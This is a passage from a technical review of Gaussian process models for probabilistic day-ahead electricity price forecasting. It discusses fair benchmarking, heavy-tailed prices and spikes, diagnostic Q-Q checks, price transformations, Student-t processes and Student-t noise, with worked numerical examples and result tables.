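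They describe the GP as good at interpolation but not very promising on new data. Their point forecast results do not support this, since the GP had lower errors than both benchmarks in all three years. The problem was its intervals. To address this, they averaged the GP's forecasts and interval endpoints with those of support vector regression, which ignores errors below a set tolerance and penalises larger ones only in proportion to their size, so outliers affect it less. The support vector regression intervals came from conformal prediction, which sets the width from the size of past errors.

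| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, GP | €13.2 | €28.5 | €15.4 |
| Mean absolute error, neural network | €14.3 | €31.6 | €16.3 |
| Mean absolute error, LEAR | €15.3 | €39.1 | €19.2 |
| Mean absolute error, GP and support vector regression | €12.9 | €27.8 | €15.2 |
| Coverage of 95% interval, GP | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Average width, GP | €29 | €52 | €52 |
| Coverage of 95% interval, GP and support vector regression | 86% | 90% | 98% |
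| Average width, GP and support vector regression | €67 | €189 | €148 |

Adding support vector regression reduced the GP's mean absolute error by only 1% to 3%. Diebold-Mariano tests showed no significant difference between the GP and the combined model in any year, and the GP alone had lower percentage errors in 2021 and 2022. The combined model was significantly better than LEAR in all three years, but better than the neural network only in 2022.

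A rough calculation suggests that the GP's intervals were too narrow even for normal errors, so the spikes and heavy-tailed noise that Das and colleagues blame are not needed to explain the poor coverage. If the errors in 2022 were normal, a mean absolute error of €28.5 would imply a standard deviation of about €36, and a 95% interval would need to be about €140 wide. An interval of €52 would contain about 54% of prices, close to the 58% they found. The same calculation gives 83% for 2023, matching their result, and 62% for 2021, below the actual 74%. One likely cause is the missing noise term in their printed interval formula. Another is that each model had only 365 observations of 248 inputs, which makes overconfidence likely.

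The average width was also the same in 2022 and 2023, although the errors in 2022 were almost twice as large. Averaging with the second method raised the coverage mainly by making the intervals much wider. In 2023, normally distributed errors of the observed size would have needed a width of about €76, and the combined intervals were almost twice as wide. Restoring the noise might have raised the coverage as much with narrower intervals, but Das and colleagues didn't test this.

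Two features of the study limit what it shows about GPs as a benchmark. LEAR and the neural network gave no intervals, so the comparison covers only point forecasts. The researchers decided to add support vector regression after looking at results for 2022, one of their test years, so the combined model's results for that year are probably a little too favourable.

### Making the comparison fair

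A badly prepared GP makes a new method look better than it is. Suppose that prices vary by time of day with a standard deviation of €20, and that everything else adds an independent standard deviation of €15. If a GP has only an RBF kernel on time with a short length scale, today's prices barely affect its forecast for tomorrow evening, which is close to the average price with a standard deviation of €25. Its expected CRPS is €14.1. A method that also models the usual daily pattern has an expected CRPS of €8.5, which is 40% lower. That improvement comes entirely from the daily pattern, which a GP with a periodic kernel could also have captured.

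The kernel therefore needs as much tuning as the new method. Tan and colleagues illustrate demand forecasting with a single RBF kernel, a variance of 1 and 50 steps of optimisation, which is fine for a demonstration but would be a weak benchmark for prices. Priors on the hyperparameters are also worth including, because they considerably improved the forecasts of Corani and colleagues.

Even a small mistake in the kernel can lead to worse decisions based on the forecasts. Arpino and colleagues simulated three investments with repeating patterns and forecast their values with two sets of GPs. One set used the correct Matérn-3/2 form inside its periodic kernels, and the other used the smoother RBF form. The forecasts looked almost the same, but the portfolio chosen with the wrong kernel had a return of 2.4 per unit of risk, against 3.4 with the correct one. This was a single simulated example,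 so the difference could be larger or smaller in other cases.

For models with many inputs, tuning includes the length-scales. The kernel that Das and colleagues used has two parts, each with a single length-scale for all 248 inputs. After scaling, the residual load forecast for 8 pm tomorrow therefore counts no more than the one for 3 am a week ago. This GP cannot drop irrelevant inputs as LEAR can. Arpino and colleagues gave each of their two loads its own length-scale. Doing this for 248 inputs would create too many hyperparameters, but a researcher could use one length-scale for past prices, one for load and one for renewable output. The researcher should choose among these options using days before the test period.

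All models should also have the same information. If a neural network uses wind forecasts and the GP sees only past prices, the difference in their scores includes the effect of the wind forecasts. Training windows can differ if the researcher chooses the best one for each model in the same way. A 14-day window for every model would handicap LEAR, which has 247 coefficients to estimate for each hour, and a window of several years could make an exact GP impractical to compute.

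The refitting schedule also affects the comparison. If researchers refit the new method every day but leave the GP's hyperparameters at their January values, the GP's intervals will stay too narrow when prices become more volatile in summer. The comparison would then favor the new method because of daily updates that the GP could also have had. If daily refitting takes too much compute, researchers can refit both models weekly.

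Leaving out the noise has a large effect on some scores and hardly any on others. In the two-day example with a noise variance of 400, the correct standard deviation for tomorrow's price is €25.4, but a GP that omits the noise reports €15.7. If prices follow the correct distribution, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | Coverage of 95% interval | Winkler score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| With noise | 95% | 119 | €14.4 |
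| Without noise | 77% | 173 | €15.0 |

A new method that predicts the same mean and includes the noise would have a 31% better Winkler score than the faulty benchmark, which omits it, but only a 4% better CRPS. When a new method improves interval scores by a lot and the CRPS by almost nothing, that is therefore a reason to check the benchmark's variance formula. Reporting the benchmark's coverage would also reveal the mistake.

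Researchers should include a score for the tails, because a GP is most likely to fail there. Arpino and colleagues averaged the pinball loss over 99 quantiles and scored the 50% and 90% intervals, but gave no separate results for expensive hours. Das and colleagues reported coverage and width but no single score for both, so readers cannot tell whether the combined model's wider intervals were worthwhile. The log score, the threshold-weighted CRPS or the pinball loss at the 1% and 99% quantiles would each give more information about extreme prices. Publishing daily scores would let others run a Diebold-Mariano test without repeating the experiment.

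Even a well-tuned GP should not be the only benchmark. Comparing the GP and the new method with a simple forecast that repeats past prices at the same hour shows whether either has learned anything useful. The new method should also be compared with LEAR or QRA, which price forecasters already use. It might beat a GP only because its forecasts have heavier tails, which QRA can also provide.

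## What price spikes and heavy tails do to the intervals

Electricity prices have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A usual measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive for one with heavier tails. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 2.65 for hourly Spanish prices from 2020 to 2024.

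That figure alone does not rule out a Gaussian process. The model assumes that each price is normally distributed given its inputs and the past prices. A histogram of all prices mixes hours with very different forecasts, so it need not be normal even if that assumption holds.

### Tails before and after the inputs

Suppose prices are around €60/MWh in 95% of hours and around €250/MWh in the other 5%, when residual load is above 55 GW, with a normal error at both levels that has a standard deviation of €10/MWh. The raw prices have an excess kurtosis of about 13, far above the Spanish figure. A GP with forecast residual load as an input can still be almost exactly right, with a 95% interval of about ±€20/MWh at either level, as long as its kernel lets the price rise steeply with load.

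Real markets partly resemble this example because the supply curve is steep when capacity is scarce. According to Agrawal and O'Sullivan, the median British price stayed within a range of about £18/MWh from 2023 to 2025, while the highest price each year rose from £260 to £620. Some of those high prices are predictable from forecasts of demand and wind. Others come from events that happen after the auction inputs are fixed, such as power station failures, so they remain in the forecast errors.

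Heavy tails in raw prices can also come from changes in the general price level. The average Spanish price rose from €34 in 2020 to €168 in 2022 and fell to €63 in 2024, so a histogram of all five years mixes very different price levels. Within individual years, excess kurtosis was 4.98 in 2022 but slightly negative in 2020, 2023 and 2024. These shifts in level cause a different problem for a GP, which a later section covers.

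A third source is changing variability. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of €10 on half of all days and €40 on the other half, their combined excess kurtosis is 2.3, although they are normal on each day. Kloster and Benth (2026), in *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets*, tested how much of the heavy tails in German prices this explains. They removed the slow trend, the weekday pattern and whatever the previous day's prices could predict. They then forecast the variance of the remainder from its size over the past day, week, month and quarter, the price level, and the share of wind and solar power. Normal 95% bands with this variance contained 94.7% of the outcomes between April 2020 and September 2025, a period that includes the energy crisis. Coverage for individual hours ranged from 93.0% to 96.5%.

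A standard GP has a constant noise variance, so its inputs can remove the first source of heavy tails but not the third. The German result suggests that much of what looks like heavy-tailed noise is normal noise whose variance changes. However, Kloster and Benth tested only 95% bands and found that their variance forecasts reacted too little when volatility jumped.

Electricity price changes can have heavy tails even after the calendar patterns are removed. Weron (2008), in *Heavy-tails and regime-switching in electricity prices*, studied daily average prices from 2001 to 2006 in Germany, Spain and two American markets. After subtracting the long-term trend and the weekly cycle, he fitted several distributions to the daily changes. In all four markets, the changes had much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The tails were heaviest in Germany and New England and lightest in Spain, where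 hydroelectric plants, which can start quickly, produced about 30% of the power.

Taking logarithms made the tails lighter. The skewness of the German price changes, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, fell from 3.99 to 0.65. But the logarithm also pushes low prices further down. Weron's analysis also used no forecasts of demand or wind, so it doesn't show how heavy the tails would be after a good model had used those forecasts.

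### Testing the errors

To test the assumption, the forecaster divides each error on new days by the standard deviation the model gave for that price. If the model is right, these standardised errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot shows the sorted errors against the values expected from that distribution. Points along the diagonal support the model. A straight but steeper line means that all the intervals are too narrow, while points that follow the diagonal in the middle and bend away at the ends indicate heavy tails.

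Errors in neighbouring hours tend to go in the same direction, which can distort a Q-Q plot. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (2021) gives an example in which the ordinary Q-Q plot suggested a bad model, but the plot looked acceptable after the correlation between errors was removed. A day-ahead forecaster can easily do this with the GP's covariance matrix, by going through the day in order and judging each error given the earlier ones. Suppose that the prices at 7 and 8 pm each have a standard deviation of €20 and a correlation of 0.9, and that both turn out €40 above the forecast. On its own, the 8 pm error is two standard deviations. Given the 7 pm error, the expected 8 pm error is €36 with a standard deviation of €8.70, so the remaining €4 is only about half a standard deviation.

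*A Gaussian process based approach for validation of multi-variable measurement systems* (2022) combines the Shapiro-Wilk test of normality with a straight line fitted to the Q-Q plot, and accepts a slope between 0.5 and 1.5. It fits the line only to the middle 95% of the plot, which for electricity prices would leave out most spikes. With a year of hourly prices, a normality test can reject a model because of departures from normality too small to matter. The size of the departure at each end of the Q-Q plot is more useful than the test's p-value.

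Coverage at a single level is a weak test. The table shows the coverage of normal intervals when the errors follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and has fairly heavy tails. In the middle column, the model has the correct standard deviation. In the last column, its intervals are narrower, so that the 50% interval has the correct coverage.

| Stated probability | Coverage with the correct standard deviation | Coverage with a correct 50% interval |
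|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 90% | 92% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

With the correct standard deviation, the 95% interval has the right coverage even though the distribution is wrong. The 94.7% coverage in the German study is therefore consistent with both normal and fairly heavy-tailed errors. The last column resembles the results of Arpino and colleagues, whose 50% intervals had the right coverage while their 90% intervals covered only about 86% of prices. If their errors followed this t distribution, a 99% interval from the same model would have missed nearly 5% of prices, about five times the intended 1%.

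Heavy tails in the plot can also disappear when the forecaster corrects some other fault. *Incorporating Correlated Nugget Effects in Multivariate Spatial Models* (2025) compares normal and heavy-tailed models of ocean measurements. Allowing for correlated measurement noise improved both and left little difference between them. A price forecaster should therefore check for missing inputs before changing the distribution.

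### When no input predicts the spikes

To see what happens to a normal forecast if spikes remain in the errors, suppose that prices in 98% of hours come from a normal distribution with mean €60 and standard deviation €15. Prices in the other 2%, about 175 hours a year, come from a normal distribution with mean €250 and standard deviation €60. Nothing known before the auction distinguishes the two kinds of hour.

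A single normal distribution fitted to these prices has a mean of 0.98 × 60 + 0.02 × 250 = €63.80. Its variance is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance between them:

0.98 × 15² + 0.02 × 60² + 0.98 × 0.02 × 190² ≈ 1,000

The standard deviation is therefore €31.60, more than twice that of an ordinary hour. Over 70% of the variance comes from the gap between the groups. The fitted distribution and the actual one have these quantiles:

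| Quantile | Fitted normal | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −€10 | €25 |
| 5% | €12 | €35 |
| 50% | €64 | €60 |
| 95% | €116 | €88 |
| 99% | €137 | €250 |
| 99.9% | €162 | €349 |

The fitted 95% interval runs from €2 to €126. A range of €31 to €89 would be enough for ordinary hours, which make up 98% of the total, so the fitted interval is about twice as wide as necessary for them. It still misses about 98% of the spikes. Its overall coverage is 98%, so a check against the 95% target would suggest that the interval is too wide.

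A 95% interval can miss the spikes and still be correct, because spikes make up only 2% of hours and the interval may leave out 2.5% at the top. The correct central interval for this market runs from €31 to €98 and misses more spikes than the normal forecast's interval does. The normal forecast's interval has the wrong width on ordinary days, and its outer quantiles are also wrong. Its 95% quantile is €28 too high and its 99% quantile is €113 too low.

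A retailer relying on the fitted normal distribution would expect an hourly price above €200 about once in 14 years, but in this market it occurs in about 140 hours every year. Because the distribution is symmetric, its lower tail matches its upper one, so it also predicts about 190 hours of negative prices a year. A battery owner who relied on it would wait for cheap hours that almost never occur.

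The pinball loss understates this error. At the 99% level, the expected loss is 3.0 for the fitted quantile of €137 and 2.3 for the correct €250. The fitted quantile is €113 too low, but its loss is only 28% higher, because the correct quantile is far above almost every price and the loss adds €0.01 for each euro of that gap. Moderate differences in pinball loss at 1% or 99% can therefore come from very large differences in the quantiles.

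### What a spike does to the fitted model

In the example, the spikes widened the intervals because they raised the fitted variance. Fitting a GP by marginal likelihood can produce this effect in more than one way. *Variational Outlier-Robust Gaussian Process Regression with Generative Modeling* (Majal and Chughtai, 2026) explains why a few extreme observations have so much influence. Normal noise penalises the square of each error, so an error of €300 counts as much as 900 errors of €10.

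The simplest response is more noise. Suppose that a GP uses a 14-day window of 336 hourly prices, and that its errors normally have a standard deviation of €10. One price then lies €300 above the curve. If the curve ignores it, the estimated noise variance is the average squared error:

(335 × 10² + 300²) / 336 ≈ 368

The standard deviation rises to €19, so one price in 336 almost doubles the noise. Three such prices would triple it.

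A shorter length-scale is the other main response, and the shape of the spike affects which one fits better. If two neighbouring hours are both three standard deviations above the mean, the pair is about 160 times more likely under a correlation of 0.9 than under independence, since one movement of the curve can account for both. If one is that high and the other is at the mean, the same correlation makes the pair far less likely. An isolated high hour therefore favours more noise, while a spike that lasts several hours favours a curve that can rise and fall quickly, which requires a larger variance, a shorter length-scale or both.

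With too much noise, the mean is a smooth line that passes well below the spike, and the band around it is wide everywhere. On quiet days, the observed prices fill only a thin strip in the middle of the band. With too short a length-scale, the mean follows almost every price and reaches the top of the spike. The band is narrow at the observations and widens soon after the last one.

scikit-learn's *Ability of Gaussian process regression (GPR) to estimate data noise-level*, an example in the documentation of a popular Python library, shows both kinds of fit on the same 20 noisy points of a wave. From one starting point, the optimiser found a noise variance of 0.525 and a length-scale of 1,000, the maximum allowed, and the mean was practically flat. From another, it found a noise variance of 0.134 and a length-scale of 0.57, and the mean followed the wave. The true noise variance was 0.09.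 The second fit had a likelihood about 160 times higher, so restarting from ten random points was enough to find it. The data contain no outliers, though. With a spike in the window, the highest peak of the likelihood may itself belong to a distorted model, and restarts would not help.

A length-scale that is too short is especially harmful to day-ahead forecasts, because today's prices then have almost no effect on the forecast for tomorrow evening. Unless the kernel has a periodic component or uses other inputs, the interval becomes as wide as the model allows.

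Neither response helps predict the next spike. With a 14-day window, the intervals are narrowest just before the first spike. They widen afterwards and stay wide for two weeks, including on days with no risk of another spike. When the spike leaves the window, they can shrink by half overnight although nothing in the market has changed.

Research on outliers mostly aims to limit their influence on the model. *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) describes GPs with normal noise as highly susceptible to extreme values and outliers, and proposes a way to reduce that susceptibility. Majal and Chughtai tested their method by adding false values to the training data and measuring the error against clean test data. This test suits faulty sensors, whose bad readings the forecaster wants to ignore, but a price of €360 is a real price that buyers paid. Reducing its influence can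 restore sensible intervals for ordinary hours, but it gives no estimate of how often such prices occur. The next section covers models that try to estimate this.

### Spanish prices under different distributions

Ciarreta and colleagues measured how much the choice of distribution matters by forecasting Spanish day-ahead prices for 2022 to 2024. They fitted a separate model for each hour of the day to the previous two years of data. They used a lasso to select among inputs that included past prices, the day of the week, the month, and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power.

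They compared a normal distribution with Johnson's SU (JSU) distribution, which transforms a normal variable to allow skew and heavy tails. JSU has four parameters, for location, scale, skewness and tail weight. In one version, only the location and scale depended on the inputs, and in another, all four parameters did. The naive benchmark was a normal distribution centred on the price from the previous day or, at weekends, the previous week. The table gives the mean absolute error and the pinball losses, all in €/MWh.

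| Measure | Naive | Normal | JSU, constant shape | JSU, varying shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 25.29 | 19.44 | 21.89 | 19.39 |
| Pinball loss, 1% quantile | 1.66 | 1.87 | 3.53 | 1.13 |
| Pinball loss, 5% quantile | 4.68 | 3.92 | 5.95 | 3.53 |
| Pinball loss, 95% quantile | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.85 | 3.41 |
| Pinball loss, 99% quantile | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

The normal model and the JSU model with varying shape had almost the same point forecast error, and their losses were equal at the 95% quantile. But the JSU model's loss was 40% lower at the 1% quantile and 17% lower at the 99% quantile. The normal model also did worse than the naive benchmark at the 1% quantile.

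These models are regressions, not GPs, but they share their inputs, data and fitting window, so the differences between them come from the assumed distribution. The result doesn't transfer directly to GPs. The normal model's variance changed with demand, wind and solar forecasts, which a standard GP's noise cannot do, so a standard GP might do worse in the tails. But the location in these regressions is a linear function of the inputs, while a GP can follow a steep supply curve, which might remove some of the skewness that JSU had to account for.

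The advantage of JSU with varying shape at the 99% quantile comes entirely from the evening. Between 7 and 8 pm, its loss was 2.41, against 5.79 for the normal model. Without the four hours from 7 to 11 pm, the two models' average losses were almost equal, at 1.19 for JSU and 1.17 for the normal. The normal model was better in ten of the 24 hours, mostly in the morning and afternoon. At 95%, the two models tied overall because JSU was clearly better in the evening but worse in the afternoon.

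At the 1% quantile, JSU with varying shape was better than the normal model in 22 hours of the day. The normal model did worst between 9 am and noon, when its loss exceeded 3. If no price had fallen below the forecast quantile, a loss of 3 would require the quantile to be €300 below the price on average. Prices must therefore have fallen well below the quantile on many days, probably when solar power pushed them towards zero. Low prices are a problem for normal intervals too, even in a market where prices rarely fall below zero.

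The poor averages for JSU with constant shape are partly due to what was probably a failed fit on a single day. At the 1% quantile, its loss was 57.16 for the hour from 2 to 3 am. In the other 23 hours it averaged 1.19, better than the normal model's 1.91. The standard error for the 2 to 3 am hour is almost as large as the loss, which happens when one day accounts for nearly all of it. The errors are consistent with one forecast of roughly €64,000/MWh, 16 times the legal maximum. The weakness at the 95% quantile is more serious because it extends over the whole afternoon. From noon to 5 pm, the loss was between 4.0 and 5.4, against about 3 for the normal model, so a model with heavy tails of the wrong shape can do worse than one without heavy tails.

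The reported significance tests probably overstate the evidence. They pool all 24 hours, and the standard errors appear to treat the hours of a day as independent. If the hours were perfectly correlated, the standard errors would be almost five times larger. The advantage at the 1% quantile is about 16 reported standard errors, so it would remain significant even then. The advantage at the 99% quantile is about five, and could become insignificant.

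### An older test with heavy-tailed noise

Forecasters asked whether heavy-tailed noise helps long before these models existed. Weron and Misiorek (2007), in *Heavy tails and electricity prices*, fitted a linear autoregression to hourly California prices from July 1999 to early April 2000. They tested it until December 2000, a period that included the start of the state's electricity crisis. They kept the equation the same and replaced the normal noise with one of three heavy-tailed distributions. The table covers the models that used demand forecasts, over the last 25 weeks of the test, which were the most volatile. The normal inverse Gaussian distribution has moderately heavy tails, and the α-stable distribution has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite.

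| Share of prices outside the interval | Normal | Normal inverse Gaussian | α-stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval (should be 50%) | 46% | 65% | 65% |
| 90% interval (should be 10%) | 14% | 18% | 19% |
| 99% interval (should be 1%) | 5.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The normal model's 99% intervals missed more than five times as many prices as they should have. The α-stable model corrected this, but its 50% and 90% intervals were too narrow, and worse than the normal model's. Heavy tails account for extreme prices as rare events, so the fitted distribution becomes narrow in the middle. If the variability of prices changes between the fitting and test periods, a narrow middle leaves out too many ordinary prices.

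No noise distribution gave clearly better point forecasts either. In the first ten weeks, which were calmer, the average daily error was 11.6% with normal inverse Gaussian or α-stable noise and 12.0% with normal noise. In the volatile weeks, normal noise was slightly better, at 17.7% against about 18.1% for the other two. The choice of noise distribution can affect the point forecast because it changes how much past spikes influence the fit, but here the effect was small.

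In both the Californian and Spanish results, a heavy-tailed distribution with one fixed shape improved the extreme upper quantile or the 99% interval but could make the rest of the forecast worse. The consistent gains in Spain came from letting the shape change with market conditions. Weron and Misiorek concluded that the improvement from normal inverse Gaussian noise did not fully justify the extra computation. Computing time is less of an obstacle now, since the Spanish study fitted each model about 26,000 times, but the €64,000 forecast suggests that numerical failures are still a problem.

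## Changing the model to allow for spikes

A forecaster who wants to keep a Gaussian process can replace one of its assumptions. The changes below are ordered from least to most effort. Transforming the prices requires no new model code, and a Student-t process only multiplies the variance by an extra factor. Student-t noise and noise that changes with the inputs both require approximate inference.

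### Transforming the prices

The forecaster applies a function to every price, fits an ordinary GP to the transformed prices and applies the inverse function to the forecast. The forecaster therefore assumes that the transformed prices, rather than the original ones, are jointly normal.

Arpino and colleagues used the logarithm in their GEFCom2014 model. *Econometric modelling and forecasting of intraday electricity prices* (2018) rules it out for Germany, where prices can be negative, and uses the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

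z = asinh((p − a)/b), where asinh(x) = log(x + √(x² + 1))

Here p is the price, a is a typical price and b is a typical spread. The function is nearly a straight line close to a and behaves like a logarithm far from a in both directions. *Electricity Price Forecasting II* (Weron, 2025) sets a to the median of past prices and b to 1.4826 times their median absolute deviation, which equals the standard deviation if the data are normal. A few spikes hardly affect either number. Weron also notes that Julia and R include the factor of 1.4826 by default while Matlab and Python do not, so a forecaster who switches languages can end up with a b that is a third too small.

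*A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) applied this function to prices from six areas and found that it removed almost all the spikes and softened the effect of the European energy crisis. The function also limits how much spikes distort the fitted model, which is the reason *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) gives for using such transformations.

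To see the effect on an interval, we can return to the two-day example and set a = €60 and b = €20. In units of b, the curve has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.0625, so the weights are still 0.08 and 0.69. The prices of €70 and €90 become 0.48 and 1.19. The forecast for tomorrow has a mean of 0.87 and a 95% interval from −0.46 to 2.19, which is symmetric. The inverse function is

p = a + b sinh(z)

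Converting the forecast from z back to euros gives a median of €80 and an interval from €50 to €148. The interval now extends €29 below the median and €69 above it, because the same step in z covers more euros when the price is further from a. A small step in z covers 15 times as many euros at €360 as at €60.

If today's price is €360 instead of €90, the transformed model's median forecast is €168 and its interval runs from €86 to €471. The untransformed model's interval ran from €242 to €295. If tomorrow's price then falls back to €60, the log score is 9.8 with the transformation and 122 without it. The transformation makes the score slightly worse on an ordinary day. When the forecast follows a price of €90 and the outcome is €95, the log score is 4.5 with it and 4.0 without it.

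Applying the inverse function to the quantiles of z gives the quantiles of the price, but applying it to the mean of z does not give the expected price. After the spike, the median forecast is €168, while the expected price is €196. For a normal z with mean μ and variance v, the expected value of sinh(z) is e^(v/2) sinh(μ). *Econometric modelling and forecasting of intraday electricity prices* notes that many studies ignore the problem or assume that z is close to zero, where the function is nearly linear. *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices* (2024) avoids the formula by drawing many values of z from its forecast and transforming each one back. A battery owner would need such simulations anyway, because a sum or difference of transformed-back prices is no longer normal.

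The model still has three faults. Before conditioning on any data, the distribution of prices is symmetric around a, so negative spikes are as likely as positive ones. The model also gives a first spike too little probability. Given only yesterday's €70, a price of €360 today is 4.5 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of a price at least that high is about 1 in 270,000. This is far better than the earlier 21 standard deviations, but the probability is still much too low for most electricity markets. Finally, the inverse function magnifies small errors in the tails. After the spike, the 99.9% quantile is €943, and a standard deviation 20% larger would raise it to about €1,400.

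### Learning the transformation

A warped Gaussian process fits the transformation φ together with the kernel. It assumes that φ(y) follows a GP, and it maximises the log-likelihood of the original prices:

log density of φ(y) under the GP + the sum of log φ′(yᵢ)

The second term uses the slope of φ at each price. Without it, the optimiser could raise the likelihood indefinitely by squeezing all the prices towards one point. The term also allows a fair comparison between models of raw and transformed prices.

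*Learning non-Gaussian Time Series using the Box-Cox Gaussian Process* (2018) points out that conditioning is as easy as for an ordinary GP, because the forecaster conditions on the transformed prices. The extra work is finding an inverse for φ. According to *State-space deep Gaussian processes with applications* (2021), one solution is to build φ from several layers of simple functions with known inverses, as in *Compositionally-Warped Gaussian Processes* (2019).

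The forecaster can also choose φ so that the prices have a given distribution. Weron's lecture describes a version that replaces each price with the normal quantile of its rank among past prices. This handles skewness as well as heavy tails, but past prices alone give no guide to values above the highest one observed.

In *Heavy-Tailed Processes for Selective Shrinkage*, Wauthier and Jordan (2010) used the same idea to turn a GP into a process with a chosen heavy-tailed distribution at each point. They showed that, with many observations at one input and a single observation elsewhere, their process pulls the isolated observation towards the prior mean more strongly than a GP does. Similarly, in the two-day example, replacing today's €90 with €360 raises the forecast by €187 in the ordinary model but raises the median by only €89 after the asinh transformation.

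*Joint Electricity Price and Load Forecasting for Data Center Battery Dispatch* (2026) still uses this approach. It passes normally distributed factors through a fitted polynomial that always increases, which produces skewed prices with near-vertical spikes. The polynomial also makes expected prices easy to compute without simulation.

A single φ applies to all hours, whatever its shape, so evening spikes also stretch the upper tail of the 3 am forecast unless the forecaster fits separate models for different hours.

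### A Student-t process

A GP's prediction interval has the same width after a spike because the variance formula does not contain the observed prices. In *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) replaced the joint normal distribution with a multivariate t distribution, which makes the variance depend on the observed values. The degrees of freedom ν must be greater than 2. Small values of ν give heavy tails, and as ν grows the process approaches a GP.

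The process is equivalent to a GP with an unknown overall scale. Imagine drawing one random number, multiplying the whole kernel by it and then drawing the prices. The forecaster does not know the number but can estimate it from how far the observed prices lie from what the kernel predicts. Shah and colleagues measure this distance by

β = (y − m)ᵀC⁻¹(y − m)

where C is the covariance table of the n observed prices, including noise. The same quantity appears in the data-fit term of the marginal likelihood. If the kernel is right, β averages n. The forecast mean is the same as for a GP, and the variance is the GP's variance multiplied by

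(ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2)

The forecast follows a t distribution with ν + n degrees of freedom. The paper's supplement has a misprint in the formula for the mean: it subtracts the prior mean instead of adding it. The main text has the correct sign.

With ν = 5 and the ordinary prices of €70 and €90, β is 2.98 and the factor is 5.98/5 ≈ 1.20. The standard deviation is therefore 1.09 times the GP's, or €14.8 instead of €13.5, and the 95% interval runs from €52 to €111. With prices of €70 and €360, β is 465 and the factor is 468/5 ≈ 93.6, so the standard deviation is 9.67 times the GP's, or €131. The mean is still €268, but the interval now runs from €7 to €530. For a retailer who could buy tomorrow's power at €250, the probability that the auction price will be higher is 56%, compared with 91% under the GP.

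All of this takes no more computation than an ordinary GP. Shah and colleagues also prove that, within a broad family called elliptical processes, only the GP and the t process have a closed-form density.

But the example makes the method look better than it is, because it has only two observations. The factor depends on the total β over the whole training window. In a window of 336 hourly prices, 335 ordinary ones add about 335 to β and the spike adds 465, so the factor is only about 2.4 and the standard deviation rises by 54%. It rises by the same proportion for every hour of the next day, and a spike 13 days ago raises it as much as one yesterday.

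Refitting a GP can have nearly the same effect. Re-estimating the kernel's overall scale by maximum likelihood, while keeping its shape fixed, multiplies the variance by β/n, which is also about 2.4 here. The t process therefore adds most when the window is short. In a separate model of the 8 pm price with 14 daily observations, one such spike would multiply the standard deviation by about 5.3.

The method also leaves the interval symmetric, so after the spike it extends as far below €268 as above it. It gives no advance warning either. Before the spike, with only yesterday's €70 observed, the t process has a slightly narrower interval than the GP.

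Shah and colleagues compared the t process with the Gaussian process on five data sets, none of which contained prices. The t process gave held-out data a higher log-likelihood on all five, but neither model had lower squared error on every data set.

| Data | Squared error, GP | Squared error, t process | Log-likelihood, GP | Log-likelihood, t process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, normal noise | 2.24 | 2.29 | −1.66 | −1.00 |
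| Simulated, t noise | 9.53 | 5.69 | −1.45 | −1.30 |
| Daily snowfall | 10.2 | 10.5 | 4.00 | 25.7 |
| Rainfall at 467 places | 6.89 | 5.71 | 4.34 | 44.4 |
| Wine quality | 4.84 | 4.20 | −1.4 | 113 |

According to the paper's caption, the t process had the lowest error on every data set, but the GP was slightly better on two of them. The snowfall result is the most relevant to electricity prices, because snowfall alternates between quiet and active seasons. On the snowfall data, the t process greatly improved the predictive distribution but did not improve the point forecast.

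Later work addresses two of the weaknesses. *Online Student-t Processes with an Overall-local Scale Structure for Modelling Non-stationary Data* (2023) combines several t processes with both shared and local scales, so one disturbance need not widen the uncertainty everywhere. It reports an advantage over Gaussian models on series that change over time, including the euro-dollar exchange rate. Xu and colleagues adapted inducing points to the t process and ran it on more than 200,000 observations. On public data sets with outliers, the error of their point predictions was at best 40% lower than that of a GP with inducing points.

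### Student-t noise

The forecaster can instead keep the normal prior for the curve and change only the noise. If r is the distance from a price to the curve, t noise with ν degrees of freedom and scale σ has a density proportional to

(1 + r²/(νσ²))^(−(ν+1)/2)

Under normal noise, a price with error r pulls on the curve with strength r/σ², so an error of €300 pulls 30 times as hard as an error of €10. Under t noise, the strength is (ν + 1)r/(νσ² + r²), which grows with r at first and then shrinks. With ν = 4 and σ = €10, the €300 error pulls only a sixth as hard as the €10 error.

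This greatly changes the forecast in the two-day example. Suppose the noise has the same variance of 25 but follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. After the €360 spike, the forecast is about €69, with an interval from €37 to €101. This is almost what the model would forecast if today's price were missing.

| Model | After €70 and €90 | After €70 and €360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | €82 (55 to 108) | €268 (242 to 295) |
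| GP on asinh prices (median) | €80 (50 to 148) | €168 (86 to 471) |
| Student-t process | €82 (52 to 111) | €268 (7 to 530) |
| GP with Student-t noise | €83 (56 to 109) | €69 (37 to 101) |

*Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) cites work in which a t process with the noise inside its kernel behaved much like a model with long-tailed noise. With fixed hyperparameters, however, the two models give different means, as the last two rows show. In the t process, the noise and the curve share one random scale, so *The Elliptical Processes* (2020) describes them as uncorrelated but not independent. A large deviation therefore makes the whole series look more volatile, whereas with independent t noise it makes one observation look unreliable.

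Which behaviour is better depends on why the price rose. *Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood* (2011) attributes outliers to faulty measurements and missing explanatory variables. Only the second cause applies to an auction. €69 is a good forecast after a one-day power station failure, but a poor one at the start of a heatwave, because the model has discarded the most useful price.

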